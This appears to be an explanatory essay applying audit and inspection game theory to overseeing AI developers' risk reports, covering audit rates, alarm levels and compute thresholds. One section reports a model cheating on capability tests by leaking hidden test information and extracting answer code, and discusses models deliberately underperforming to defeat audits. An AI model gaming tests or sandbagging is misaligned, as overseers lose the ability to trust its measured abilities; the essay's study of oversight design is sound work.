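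Under this contract, every claim of failure is audited, but Townsend shows that auditing only some of them can be better. Suppose a project earns either 100 million, of which the firm owes 60 million, or 20 million, all of which it owes. A successful firm that claims failure pays 20 million instead of 60 million, saving 40 million. If an audit exposes the lie and the firm forfeits everything, it loses the 40 million it would have kept by being honest. Auditing half of the claims is then enough to make lying unprofitable on average, at half the cost of auditing them all. Townsend calls this result "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme", meaning his own basic model.

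### Report cut-offs

*Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) applies similar reasoning to a tax authority that can commit to its audits. It compares auditing a random share of all tax returns with auditing every return that reports income below a cut-off and none above it. The cut-off policy always does at least as well as random auditing. If taxes and fines are fixed sums, it is also the cheapest policy that makes everyone report truthfully.

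*Tax Compliance*, a survey of the field by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, describes a later version in which the authority audits only a share of the returns below the cut-off. If a taxpayer caught cheating pays the missing tax plus a fine of *θ* times that tax, the share is 1/(1 + *θ*), which is the deterrence rate for a gain of 1 and a loss of *θ*. The authority sets the cut-off as high as its audit budget allows.

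To see what a cut-off can achieve, suppose 100 developers each report a danger score, and their true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer must spend 1 million on safeguards for every point it reports. If an audit finds that a developer understated its score, the developer ends up 4 million worse off per missing point than if it had reported honestly. The deterrence rate is 0.2, but the overseer can afford only ten audits.

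If the overseer draws ten of the 100 reports at random, every developer will report a score of 0, because the audit rate is only 0.1. The ten developers it catches have to install safeguards worth about 500 million in total. With a cut-off at 50, the overseer instead audits a fifth of the reports below 50 and none of the others. The 50 developers with true scores below 50 report honestly and the rest report exactly 50, so the overseer still carries out ten audits. Developers spend 3.75 billion on safeguards, compared with 5 billion if everyone were honest.

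This cut-off would suit a tax authority better than an AI overseer. A tax authority that wants revenue doesn't care which taxpayer a missing dollar comes from. But a developer whose true score is 100 reports 50 and is never audited, so the most dangerous models have the largest gaps in their safeguards. The overseer would need 20 audits instead of 10 to close those gaps.

Andreoni and colleagues explain why the best audit rate usually doesn't rise with reported income. Suppose the overseer audited danger scores of 50 more often than scores of 20. A developer that wanted to understate its score would report 20 instead of 50, so the extra audits at 50 would find only honest reports. This argument holds only if developers maximize their average payoff and the penalty is proportional to the size of the lie. The simple cut-off is the best policy only if the distribution of incomes also meets a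 certain condition.

### Audit rates that vary by report

According to *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, the economists Kim Border and Joel Sobel looked for the best schedule of random audits. They found that the audit rate should fall as reported income rises, and that taxpayers found to have reported truthfully should receive a rebate. They assumed that the authority could commit to its policy, that it could set taxes and fines as well as audit rates, and that an audit always revealed the truth. They also assumed that taxpayers cared only about their average payoff and had one of a limited number of possible incomes.

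Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied risk-averse taxpayers, who prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. The best audits may again be random, and Andreoni and colleagues report that the best policy resembles Border and Sobel's in many ways. Risk-averse taxpayers are also easier to deter because they will refuse any lie that gains nothing on average, so the deterrence rates here are more than enough for them.

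The rebate works because only honest taxpayers can collect it. *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection* (Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann, 2024) finds that a similar reward works in government procurement, where a supplier may overstate its costs. Under the best policy, the buyer pays an uninspected supplier only its reported costs, but pays a bonus if an inspection finds the supplier honest. The paper also finds that the buyer should never make inspection certain for any report.

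A rebate is useful only if the developer could otherwise gain by lying. A developer with a low-risk model is honest anyway, so rewarding it achieves nothing. Rewarding an honest "medium" report gives a developer with a medium-risk model less reason to claim "low". Border did not expect rebates to become law, and he doubted that it would be fair to reward only the honest taxpayers whom the authority happened to audit.

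### A schedule for three risk classes

Suppose the overseer sorts models into high, medium and low risk. Compared with being treated as high-risk, being treated as medium-risk is worth 15 million to a developer and being treated as low-risk is worth 40 million. If an audit exposes a false "medium" or "low" report, the developer loses 200 million. A developer caught falsely reporting "low" therefore ends up with 40 − 200 = −160 million, as in the running example.

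The deterrence rate for "low" reports is therefore still 40/200, or 0.2. The same calculation gives 15/200, or 0.075, for "medium" reports. "High" reports need no audits.

The overseer could instead let a misreport remain worth 10 million. Subtracting that 10 million from each gain before dividing by 200 gives the lower rates in the last column.

| Report | Value of the treatment (millions) | Audit rate for complete honesty | Audit rate if a misreport may earn 10 million |
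|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 15 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the lower rates, developers with high-risk models misreport because doing so earns them 10 million instead of 0. Developers with medium-risk models still report honestly because honesty earns them 15 million.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, solve this problem for any number of classes. One of their examples is an American welfare programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In their model, the audit rate for report *k* is

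*p*ₖ = (payₖ − *u*) / penₖ

where payₖ is the value of the treatment that follows the report, penₖ is the penalty for making it falsely, and *u* is the value of a misreport. They call audit rates equalised when they give several false reports the same value, as the lower rates do in the example. They also prove that any fixed schedule creates a truth-telling threshold. Everyone who would earn more than *u* by being honest is honest, and everyone who would earn less misreports.

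Tolerating some misreports is rarely worthwhile in this example. Suppose 20 of 100 models are high-risk, 30 are medium-risk and 50 are low-risk. Ensuring complete honesty requires 12.25 audits on average. At the lower rates, the overseer carries out 11.25 audits if all 20 developers with high-risk models report "low". This saves 5 million, the cost of one audit, but misses 17 misreports that do 1.7 billion of harm. The lower rates would be cheaper only if fewer than about one model in 360 were high-risk.

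Allowing 10 million is never the best choice. At any value between 0 and 15 million, the same developers misreport and the overseer's average loss changes linearly with the value, so the overseer does best near one end of this range. Das and colleagues use this to narrow the search to a short list of schedules, with only 12 to compare when there are three classes.

Small differences in audit rates can also change which false report the remaining liars choose. If the overseer audits 15% of "low" reports and 2.5% of "medium" reports, a developer with a high-risk model is indifferent between reporting "low" and "medium". If the overseer audits 15.1% of "low" reports instead, a false "low" is worth 9.8 million and a false "medium" is still worth 10 million, so these developers all report "medium" and their models at least receive medium-risk safeguards.

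The report most favourable to the developer does not always need the most audits. If the penalty for a false "low" report were 600 million instead of 200 million, the auditor would need to check only 6.7% of "low" reports to ensure complete honesty, but still 7.5% of "medium" ones. In Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann's procurement model, the inspection rate need not rise with the supplier's reported cost. The government buys less from a supplier that claims very high costs, so a large exaggeration may be less profitable than a moderate one.

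### Assuming the worst outcome

When developers are indifferent between their options, several outcomes are possible. Das and colleagues assume the worst one for the overseer, whereas Maschler assumed the best. The choice of assumption makes little difference if the overseer can choose its audit rate freely, because it can set the rate slightly above the deterrence rate.

The assumption matters more when the overseer has a fixed number of audits. Suppose it has 12.25 audits on average for the 100 developers in the example, which is just enough if everyone is honest. If everyone reports "low" instead, the audit rate for those reports is only 0.1225. A misreport then earns 15.5 million, more than honesty earns for a medium-risk or high-risk model, so nobody has a reason to stop lying. The same number of audits can support either complete honesty or mass misreporting.

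Das and colleagues calculate that this failure is possible when the audit budget is below the number of reports multiplied by the difference in value between the two best treatments, divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the best one. In the example, this is 100 × (40 − 15)/200, or 12.5 audits. With more audits than this, the overseer can in theory rule out mass misreporting by announcing how it will change its audit rates if the mix of reports differs from what it expected.

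If the audit budget isn't fixed, the overseer gains nothing by adjusting audit rates to the mix of reports. Das and colleagues prove this assuming that the penalty rises no faster, in proportion, than the value of the treatment. The 200 million penalty in the example meets this condition, but the 600 million penalty for a false "low" report does not, because it is three times the penalty for "medium" while the treatment is worth only 2.7 times as much. The proof works because one developer's report doesn't noticeably change the overall mix, so each developer treats the resulting audit rates as given. The overseer can therefore use fixed rates to reach any outcome that it could reach by adjusting them.

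This reasoning applies better to millions of welfare claims than to a dozen AI developers. If an overseer expects four high-risk models and receives only three "high" reports, it can suspect that a developer may have underreported, and each developer knows that its own report could change the audit rates. Das and colleagues leave open the cases where there are few agents and where audits can be inaccurate.

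They also give a method for an overseer that doesn't know how common each class is and must learn by trying different schedules. Their upper bound on its average shortfall per round shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so a bound one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many rounds. This is too slow to be useful for developers that report a few times a year.

### When the overseer cannot commit

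It is especially hard to believe that an authority will follow an audit schedule aimed at the reports people are tempted to file falsely, because if Reinganum and Wilde's cut-off works, the authority audits only people who had no reason to lie. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) therefore studies an authority that decides whom to audit only after reading the returns.

Suppose there are two risk classes and 30% of models are high-risk. The overseer does not audit "high" reports. As in the equilibrium without commitment described earlier, it has to audit 20% of "low" reports to keep developers indifferent, and it is willing to do so only if 6.25% of them are false. Let *m* be the probability that a developer with a high-risk model misreports. The "low" reports then consist of 0.3*m* false ones and 0.7 true ones, as shares of all developers, so

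0.3*m* / (0.3*m* + 0.7) = 0.0625

This gives a probability of *m* = 0.156, which is higher than the earlier 0.0625 because the false reports are now mixed with reports from developers whose models really are low-risk.

If high-risk models become less common, the overseer is willing to audit only if each of their developers misreports more often. Once fewer than 6.25% of models are high-risk, auditing isn't worthwhile even if all of these developers misreport, so the overseer never audits and they all misreport. The table shows the results for 1,000 developers.

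| High-risk models | Audit rate for "low" reports | Share of high-risk developers that misreport | Overseer's loss without commitment (billions) | Overseer's loss with commitment (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0 | 100% | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 60% | 6.00 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 15.6% | 4.67 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 6.7% | 3.33 | 0.50 |

An overseer that can commit should audit whenever more than about 1% of models are high-risk. Without commitment, it ignores every report until the share reaches 6.25%, and its loss is greatest at that point. The 6.25% threshold is based on an illustrative harm of 100 million per missed misreport. If the average harm were 1 billion, the threshold would be about 0.5%.

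Graetz and colleagues also allow for taxpayers who are always honest. In their simple model, according to Caltech, changing the share of other, "strategic" taxpayers doesn't affect the number of audits or lies. In the example with 300 high-risk models, about 47 developers misreport. If only half of the 300 developers would consider lying, each of these lies twice as often, so the total is the same. Wilde concluded that campaigns urging people to be good citizens might be beside the point. But if fewer than 47 would consider lying, the overseer stops auditing and all of those developers lie. Persuading any one of them to be honest then reduces the number of misreports.

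### Committing to the consequences instead

An overseer may find it easier to commit to how it treats developers than to how often it audits them. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) considers a regulator that sets pollution limits for firms. Each firm knows how strict a limit it could bear, and the regulator can find out by inspecting the firm.

If the regulator can commit to the limits but not to its inspections, it can still make the inspections credible by announcing that if a firm's report should trigger an inspection and none takes place, the firm will face a limit so strict that it would shut down. The regulator would gain nothing from a shutdown, so it has a reason to inspect. Ahmadzadeh proves that this achieves as much as committing to both would if the regulator could not inspect at random. Committing only to inspections never achieves more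 than this and sometimes achieves less, because the regulator may have to inspect extra firms to make its later decisions believable.

An AI overseer could adopt a similar rule that requires full high-risk safeguards for every model until an audit confirms it is low-risk. The overseer will want to carry out the audits if holding back a harmless model costs it more than 5 million. With 1,000 developers and 30% high-risk models, it would audit all 700 "low" reports at a cost of 3.5 billion. This is less than the loss of 4.67 billion without commitment but five times the 0.7 billion that believable random audits would cost. This rule would also take far more auditors, since the overseer carries out only about 150 audits without commitment.

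### Investigating before the audit

A brief investigation can help the overseer decide which "low" reports deserve a full audit. Suppose that an investigation costs 0.5 million and flags 80% of false "low" reports and 10% of true ones. The overseer investigates a quarter of the "low" reports and fully audits every flagged report. A false report then has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance of exposure, which is enough to deter false reporting. The average cost per honest "low" report falls from 1 million to 0.25 million.

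The investigation also helps an overseer that cannot commit, because a flagged report is much more likely than the average one to be false. With these figures, checking a flagged report becomes worthwhile once 1.7% of "low" reports are false, compared with 6.25% without the investigation. Developers would therefore misreport less often, and the overseer's average loss per "low" report would fall from 6.25 million to about 1.65 million.

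These savings depend on developers not knowing what raises a flag. If they learned to avoid flags and the investigation flagged only 20% of false reports, the overseer would have to investigate every "low" report. The average cost would return to 1 million per honest report, the same as without any investigation.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a system of this kind in the 1980s. According to Caltech, the IRS audited 50,000 randomly chosen returns line by line every two or three years and used the results to build a secret formula for selecting other returns to audit. An AI overseer that receives a few dozen reports a year could not build a reliable formula this way and would have to depend more on expert judgement and tips from employees.

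### What tax audits show about independent information

The IRS also automatically compared returns with employers' reports of wages paid. Any mismatch led to an audit, so lying about wages was futile. In Graetz and colleagues' model, the government would collect more if more third parties had to report.

A randomised experiment in Denmark supports the importance of third-party reports. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by the economist Henrik Kleven and co-authors, describes how the tax authority thoroughly audited half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties had reported and substantial for income that only the taxpayer had reported. The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit, which raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

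Total evasion can still be large where such information is incomplete. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, cite an IRS estimate that individuals underreported their taxes by $278 billion a year between 2014 and 2016, or 16.7% of what they owed. They also find that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance, while cheaper audits by post sometimes reduce it. An overseer that replaced visits with written questions might therefore save less than it expected.

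Independent information could greatly reduce how often an overseer must audit AI developers. If outside records exposed one false "low" report in ten without an audit, the deterrence rate in the running example would fall from 0.2 to 0.11. If they exposed one in five, the overseer would need no audits. Chip sales records and cloud companies' billing records could help check reports of training compute in this way.

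However, a developer that owns its data centres has no outside supplier of computing power to report on it, and one that rents may rent from a company that has invested in it. No third party routinely measures what an unreleased model can do, so reports about capabilities are more like self-reported income than wages reported by an employer. Better compute records might lead a developer to misreport its test results instead.

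An overseer of a few large AI firms could not repeat the Danish experiment either. If it audited 12 developers and found no misreports, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, since a rate that high would produce 12 honest reports in a row about 5% of the time. Audits also find only what auditors can detect. Graetz and colleagues note that the IRS's random audits could miss hidden cash income and usually missed people who filed no return. An audit of an AI developer could likewise miss an ability that its tests fail to bring out, or a model the developer never reported.

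## How large a discrepancy should count as a misreport?

An audit often produces a measurement that doesn't clearly show whether a report is true. For example, if an auditor estimates a developer's training compute from power bills and chip records, the result will differ somewhat from the reported figure even if the report is true. The overseer's alarm level is the largest gap it tolerates.

In their 2002 survey, Avenhaus and colleagues present inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing, the statistical method for deciding which of two explanations fits a measurement better. The size of a drug's effect in a trial doesn't depend on the test the researchers plan to use, but a developer facing an audit can choose a size of falsification that the test is likely to miss.

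Suppose the auditor's errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5% of the reported figure. Let *s* be the alarm level and *m* the size of the falsification, both in standard deviations. The false alarm probability *a* and the detection probability *d* are then

*a* = 1 − Φ(*s*)

*d* = Φ(*m* − *s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than *x* standard deviations above its average. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, use the same formulas to test whether somebody has removed material from a nuclear plant.

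If the true figure is 10% above the reported one, the understatement is two standard deviations. With an alarm level of 1.645 standard deviations, the overseer raises an alarm when its estimate is more than 8.2% above the report. It then wrongly flags 5% of the true reports it audits and catches 64% of the false ones. Raising the alarm level to 2.33 standard deviations increases the required gap to about 11.7%, which reduces false alarms to 1% and detection to 37%.

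### Alarm levels and audit rates

Suppose the overseer never discovers that an alarm was false, so an honest developer loses the same 160 million as one that lied. With audit probability *p*, honesty earns the developer −160*ap* on average and a misreport earns 40 − 200*dp*. Setting these equal gives the deterrence rate:

*p* = 40 / (200*d* − 160*a*)

This is about 0.33 at the lower alarm level and 0.55 at the higher one. Each percentage point of false alarms cancels out 0.8 points of detection, because a developer that might be punished even for an honest report has less to gain from honesty.

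The table shows the results for a falsification of two standard deviations. The last two columns give average costs per honest report, in millions of dollars, when the overseer audits at the deterrence rate.

| Alarm level (standard deviations) | False alarm probability | Detection probability | Deterrence rate | Cost of audits | Developer's loss from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 19% | 87% | 0.28 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
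| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 0.33 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 0.47 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.55 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | Above 1 | – | – |

An overseer that cares only about its own budget would set the alarm level at 0.89 standard deviations, which requires the fewest audits. At that level, it would wrongly accuse almost a fifth of the honest developers it audits. If it also counts the cost of false accusations, the best level is about 2.15, where the two costs total 3.5 million. At three standard deviations, it would almost never accuse an honest developer, but it could not deter this misreport even by auditing every report.

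The highest alarm level that still deters misreporting is about 2.8, and it requires the overseer to audit everyone. Avenhaus and Okada derive the same balance for an inspector that checks every case and announces its test in advance. The inspector sets the false alarm probability so that the other side is indifferent between complying and using the falsification that is hardest to detect. With the figures here, that probability is 0.23%, and the inspector detects 20% of violations.

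A second measurement can reduce both costs. Suppose the overseer counts a report as a misreport only if two independent estimates both exceed the 1.645 level. The false alarm probability falls to 0.25% and the detection probability to 41%. A single estimate with the same false alarm probability would detect only 21% of misreports. The deterrence rate is 0.49, and the two costs total about 2.8 million, since few honest reports need the second estimate. The second estimate adds little, however, if both rely on the same faulty power records.

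*Governing AI Forgetting* uses the opposite rule, which counts a report as a misreport if it fails any one test. If each of the four tests in the earlier example also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, this rule counts 18.5% of true reports as misreports, and the deterrence rate is 0.45 instead of 0.34.

The overseer can also make false alarms less harmful. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that an alarm leads to a check that reveals what happened, so a false alarm harms the operator less than a true one. If disproving a false alarm cost an honest developer 10 million instead of 160 million, the deterrence rate at the 1.645 level would be 0.31.

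### Spreading a falsification over several figures

A developer that reports several figures can spread its falsification across them. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. They compare the amount of material a plant should hold according to its records with the amount actually there, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". An operator can remove a little in each accounting period, so that every difference looks like a measurement error.

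Avenhaus and Zamir solve this in two steps. They first fix the false alarm probability and assume that the operator has decided to cheat. This gives a zero-sum game in which the inspector chooses a test, the operator chooses how to divide the removal among the periods, and the payoff is the detection probability. The solution is the highest detection probability the inspector can guarantee for that false alarm probability. They then use these pairs of probabilities in a non-zero-sum game, in which false alarms leave both sides worse off. Solving it determines how many false alarms the inspector should accept and how often the operator cheats.

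Suppose a developer reports the compute used in four training runs, and the auditor's estimate for each has a standard deviation of 5 units. The developer wants to hide 20 units in total. If the auditor tests each run separately and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, it has a 96% chance of catching a developer that hides all 20 units in one run, but only a 37% chance if the developer hides 5 units in each.

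The auditor could instead add up the four differences before testing. Their sum has a standard deviation of 10 units, so the falsification is two standard deviations however the developer divides it, and the auditor catches it 64% of the time. This test is less likely to catch a clumsy developer than testing each difference separately, but more likely to catch a careful one. In Avenhaus and Zamir's model, too, the best test uses the total over all periods. They find no such simple answer when early detection matters and the operator can stop partway after a suspicious measurement, so they solve that game numerically.

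The developer will hide more in the figures that the auditor measures less precisely. In the four-run example, if one estimate had twice the standard deviation of the others, the developer would do best to hide four times as much in that run as in each of the others. Checking only a sample of the records behind a figure adds to the uncertainty, as *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic* (Franklin, 1984) shows for nuclear accounts.

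A developer can also combine falsified records with missing ones, for instance by attributing some chip-hours to harmless work and leaving others out of its accounts. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* reports that, under certain assumptions, the best test for one period combines the gap in the plant's own accounts with the total difference between the operator's and the inspector's measurements. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* compares a test based on these two quantities with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better cheating explains the data than honesty does. The likelihood-ratio test does better when the operator both removes material and falsifies data.

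### Dividing limited precision between different harms

Sometimes the auditor can choose which figures to measure most precisely. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study audits that protect people's privacy by adding random noise to statistics about an AI system's harms, such as its error rate for each group of people. A privacy budget limits how precise the statistics can be overall. The auditor divides this budget, along with its staff for follow-up investigations, among the statistics. The developer sees the plan and puts more effort into reducing the harms the auditor will see most clearly.

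In the paper's worked example, a system causes three equally large harms, but the auditor considers the first harm three times as important as each of the others. If the auditor divides its resources equally among the harms, the developer reduces each by about 16%. If the auditor devotes 60% of its staff and 80% of its privacy budget to the first harm, the developer reduces that harm by 31% and the other two by 5% each.

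Burnat and Davidson measure success by an "observability gap", which gives more weight to harms that are important and hard for the auditor to see. In their example, the new plan reduces this gap by 17% but reduces the total remaining harm, weighted by importance, by only about 5%, so most of the improvement comes from the auditor seeing the important harm better.

They prove that a developer's strategic response can make matters worse than dividing its effort equally would. This happens in their two-harm case, where the harms start out equal, the auditor sees one less clearly, and that one counts at least as much as the other in the gap. A strategic response may help, though, if it shifts effort towards the more important harm. They also show that auditing each harm in proportion to its original size is not always best.

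The Strategic Private Audit Design method adjusts the auditor's plan step by step while predicting the developer's response. In simulations where all harms were equally important, it reduced the gap by 5–14% compared with equal division. When harms differed in importance, it reduced the gap by 20–44% compared with equal division and beat a plan based only on importance by 13–20%. At the tightest privacy budget, the plans performed about equally well. The simulated developers respond perfectly to the announced plan, and nobody has yet tested whether real developers do.

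### Choosing how much to falsify

Avenhaus and Zamir fix the total amount that a dishonest operator removes. They assume that the operator gains nothing from removing less than a critical amount, such as enough for a weapon, and nothing extra from removing more. An AI developer may gain even from a small falsification, as in the earlier example of slightly overstated safeguards.

Suppose each standard deviation of falsification is worth 20 million to the developer, and it still loses 160 million if caught. At the 1.645 alarm level, deterring a falsification of two standard deviations requires auditing 33% of reports, compared with 52% for one standard deviation and 74% for half of one. Below about 0.15 standard deviations, even auditing every report would not deter falsification, because an audit can hardly distinguish such a small lie from the truth.

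If the overseer audits a third of reports, the developer's best choice is to falsify by about one standard deviation, which earns it 7 million more than honesty. If the overseer raises its audit rate to 52%, the best falsification shrinks to about half a standard deviation, but this still earns the developer 3 million more than honesty.

The overseer could deter even the smallest falsifications by lowering the alarm level to 0.89 and auditing 43% of reports, but false alarms would then cost each honest developer 13 million on average. It will often be better to tolerate small misreports that do little harm and spend the money on more precise measurement. Halving the measurement error would turn a falsification of two standard deviations into one of four. In the two-standard-deviation example, this would be worthwhile even if it raised the cost of an audit from 5 million to almost 15 million.

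Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, consider an authority that must approve or reject applicants based on a test they can falsify at a cost. They find that the best test sets a stricter standard than the authority really needs. Applicants that meet the real standard then falsify their results to reach the stricter one, which does no harm. The test also gives applicants below the real standard some chance of approval, to make falsifying up to the stricter standard less attractive to them.

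*Governing AI Forgetting* lets the operator choose how thoroughly to remove the influence of data that people have asked it to delete. A number *ε* measures how much influence may remain. At *ε* = 0, nobody could distinguish the model from one that had never seen the data. Removing more influence makes the model less accurate, so the operator weighs accuracy against the risk of a fine.

In the paper's model, more tests lead the operator to remove more of the data's influence, but each additional test achieves less than the one before. Surprisingly, an auditor may do best to run fewer tests as deletion requests increase, if requests are already numerous and fines are high. More requests make proper deletion more costly, so the operator does it less thoroughly, and its violations become easier to detect. The paper notes that China, with high fines and probably many requests, has reduced required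 audits, while some EU countries have increased theirs. This fits the model, but a comparison of two regions that differ in many other ways is weak evidence for it.

The paper also finds that announcing the number of tests, rather than keeping it secret, always raises the auditor's payoff. But if the auditor cares enough about revenue from fines, it will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the operator will delete less thoroughly. In simulations based on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, announced audits raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the operator's by up to 75%, compared with an existing method. The auditor's payoff includes fines, so these figures do not measure how well the operator complied.

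The paper is probably too optimistic about detection. Its main analysis ignores false alarms and assumes that a single test catches a violation with probability 1 − e^(−*ε*), which is 63% at *ε* = 1. But its Lemma 1 implies that, ignoring a tiny term, the detection probability is at most e^*ε* times the false alarm probability. With a 5% false alarm rate, a test at *ε* = 1 could catch at most about 14% of violations. At *ε* = 0.1 the limit is 5.5%, so the auditor would flag a slightly non-compliant operator hardly more often than a compliant one. The paper reports that its main insights hold when it includes false alarms, but it still assumes the more favourable limit on detection.

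### False alarms and honest developers

If audits deter every misreport, then every alarm is false. If 1,000 developers report honestly and the overseer audits a third of them at the 1.645 alarm level, it will wrongly accuse about 17. An overseer that understands this will be tempted to ignore alarms, just as it is tempted to skip audits, so it has to commit to its alarm level as well as its audit rate.

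An alarm may be weak evidence even when some developers lie. If 6.25% of reports are false, as in the equilibrium without commitment found earlier, only about 46% of alarms at the 1.645 level come from real misreports. This is another reason to measure again after an alarm before imposing a penalty.

When an audit scheme is voluntary, false alarms can also drive honest developers away. Suppose a scheme certifies models as low-risk. The certificate is worth 2 million to an honest developer with a low-risk model, because most of its customers already trust it. It is worth 40 million to a dishonest developer whose high-risk model would otherwise be hard to sell. A developer that fails an audit loses the certificate and another 160 million. With the 1.645 alarm level and an audit rate of 30%, the honest developer would lose 0.4 million on average by joining, so it stays out. The dishonest developer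 would gain 1.7 million on average, so it joins, and the scheme certifies only high-risk models.

Auditing 32% of applicants would keep out both the honest and the dishonest developer, leaving the scheme with no members. The overseer can instead attract only the honest developer by raising the alarm level to 2.33 and the audit rate to 54%. False alarms then cost the honest developer less than 0.9 million on average, so joining is worthwhile, while the dishonest developer does slightly better by staying out.

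*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can keep non-compliant AI providers out of a market without losing compliant ones. In the paper's setup, a provider pays a fee for a licence, and its model's test results determine how much the licence allows it to earn. If the fee is 15 and the most a provider can earn is 250, the regulator should design the test so that a non-compliant model has at most a 6% (15/250) chance of passing, because its provider then cannot expect to earn more than the fee. A compliant provider will enter if its model's chance of passing is higher than 6%.

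They prove that a regulator can achieve both aims only if any random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. The set of non-compliant test results must also include its boundary. Many reasonable rules fail the first condition. For example, a rule might require a model to answer more than 70% of questions correctly in both medicine and law. If one model scores 90% in medicine and 60% in law, and another scores the reverse, neither complies. But a company that sends each question to one of the two at random scores 75% in both subjects. If the regulator rejects this result, it must also reject a single model that honestly scores 75% in both.

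The same problem usually arises when a regulator requires developers to pass every item on a checklist, even if each item satisfies the condition on its own. The regulator can keep out all non-compliant providers by also banning every mixture, but this excludes some compliant ones. It could instead test a weighted average of the scores, which satisfies the condition but lets good results in one subject offset poor results in another.

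Singh and colleagues test the theory in three small experiments. In one, a provider mixes three prohibited sets of results equally and gets a profitable licence from a regulator that tests only against each set separately. A regulator that also tests against mixtures keeps this provider out. In another, models tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. A model that relies on the background instead of the bird cannot recover its fee of 15, while a model trained to avoid this mistake reaches the maximum of 250. The theory assumes providers know how their own models will perform and stay out of the market if they expect a loss.

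### Measuring what a model can do

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on how to turn test results into a figure. For reports about an AI model's abilities, the choice of method can matter more than the alarm level. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

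The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
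|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

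Suppose a developer had reported a time horizon of eight hours for such a model. That falls within the interval if cheating counts as failure, but below it if the auditor discards the cheating attempts. The overseer could therefore call the same report true or false without changing its alarm level. If the overseer chose the scoring rule after seeing the results, a developer could not know in advance whether an honest report would pass. The overseer should publish the rule, including what counts as cheating, before it runs the test. It also needs to settle the wording of the tasks, since METR believes wording can affect how often a model cheats.

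Measurement error can be large even when there is no dispute over cheating. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A developer could considerably understate such a model's ability before the gap exceeded normal measurement error.

A model may also perform worse in a test than in use, either because the developer trained it to or because it recognises the test and holds back. Suppose a developer understates a model's ability by two standard deviations, and the model underperforms in the audit by 1.5. The auditor sees a gap of only half a standard deviation, and the probability of detection at the 1.645 alarm level falls from 64% to 13%. If the model underperforms by the full two standard deviations, the auditor flags the false report only 5% of the time, as often as it would flag a true one, so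 no audit rate can deter the misreport.

Repeating the test doesn't help if the model holds back every time, because averaging removes random errors but not a consistent bias. The auditor needs other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or records of how it behaves when the developer uses it internally. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and told it about incidents during internal use. METR found that the model often reasoned about how it was being evaluated. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect, but warned that if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.

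## What do developers do when the line is fixed and public?

A model's abilities are hard to measure, so laws aimed at the most powerful AI models mostly start from figures that are easier to measure, such as the compute used in training or the developer's revenue. The thresholds are public and may stay the same for years, so developers can plan around them.

Suppose a developer expects its next model to end up slightly above a compute line. It could train the model as planned and underreport the compute. It could arrange the work so that the accounting rules count less of it, for example by using one model to teach another. Or it could train a smaller model that stays below the line. Auditing the developer's reports deters only underreporting, because the other two options let it report truthfully.

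### Where the lines are

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

California's compute line is ten times higher. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have more duties. Affiliates' revenue counts too, but only if they control the developer, are controlled by it or share its controlling owner. A start-up could therefore spend billions of dollars from investors on training and remain below the revenue line.

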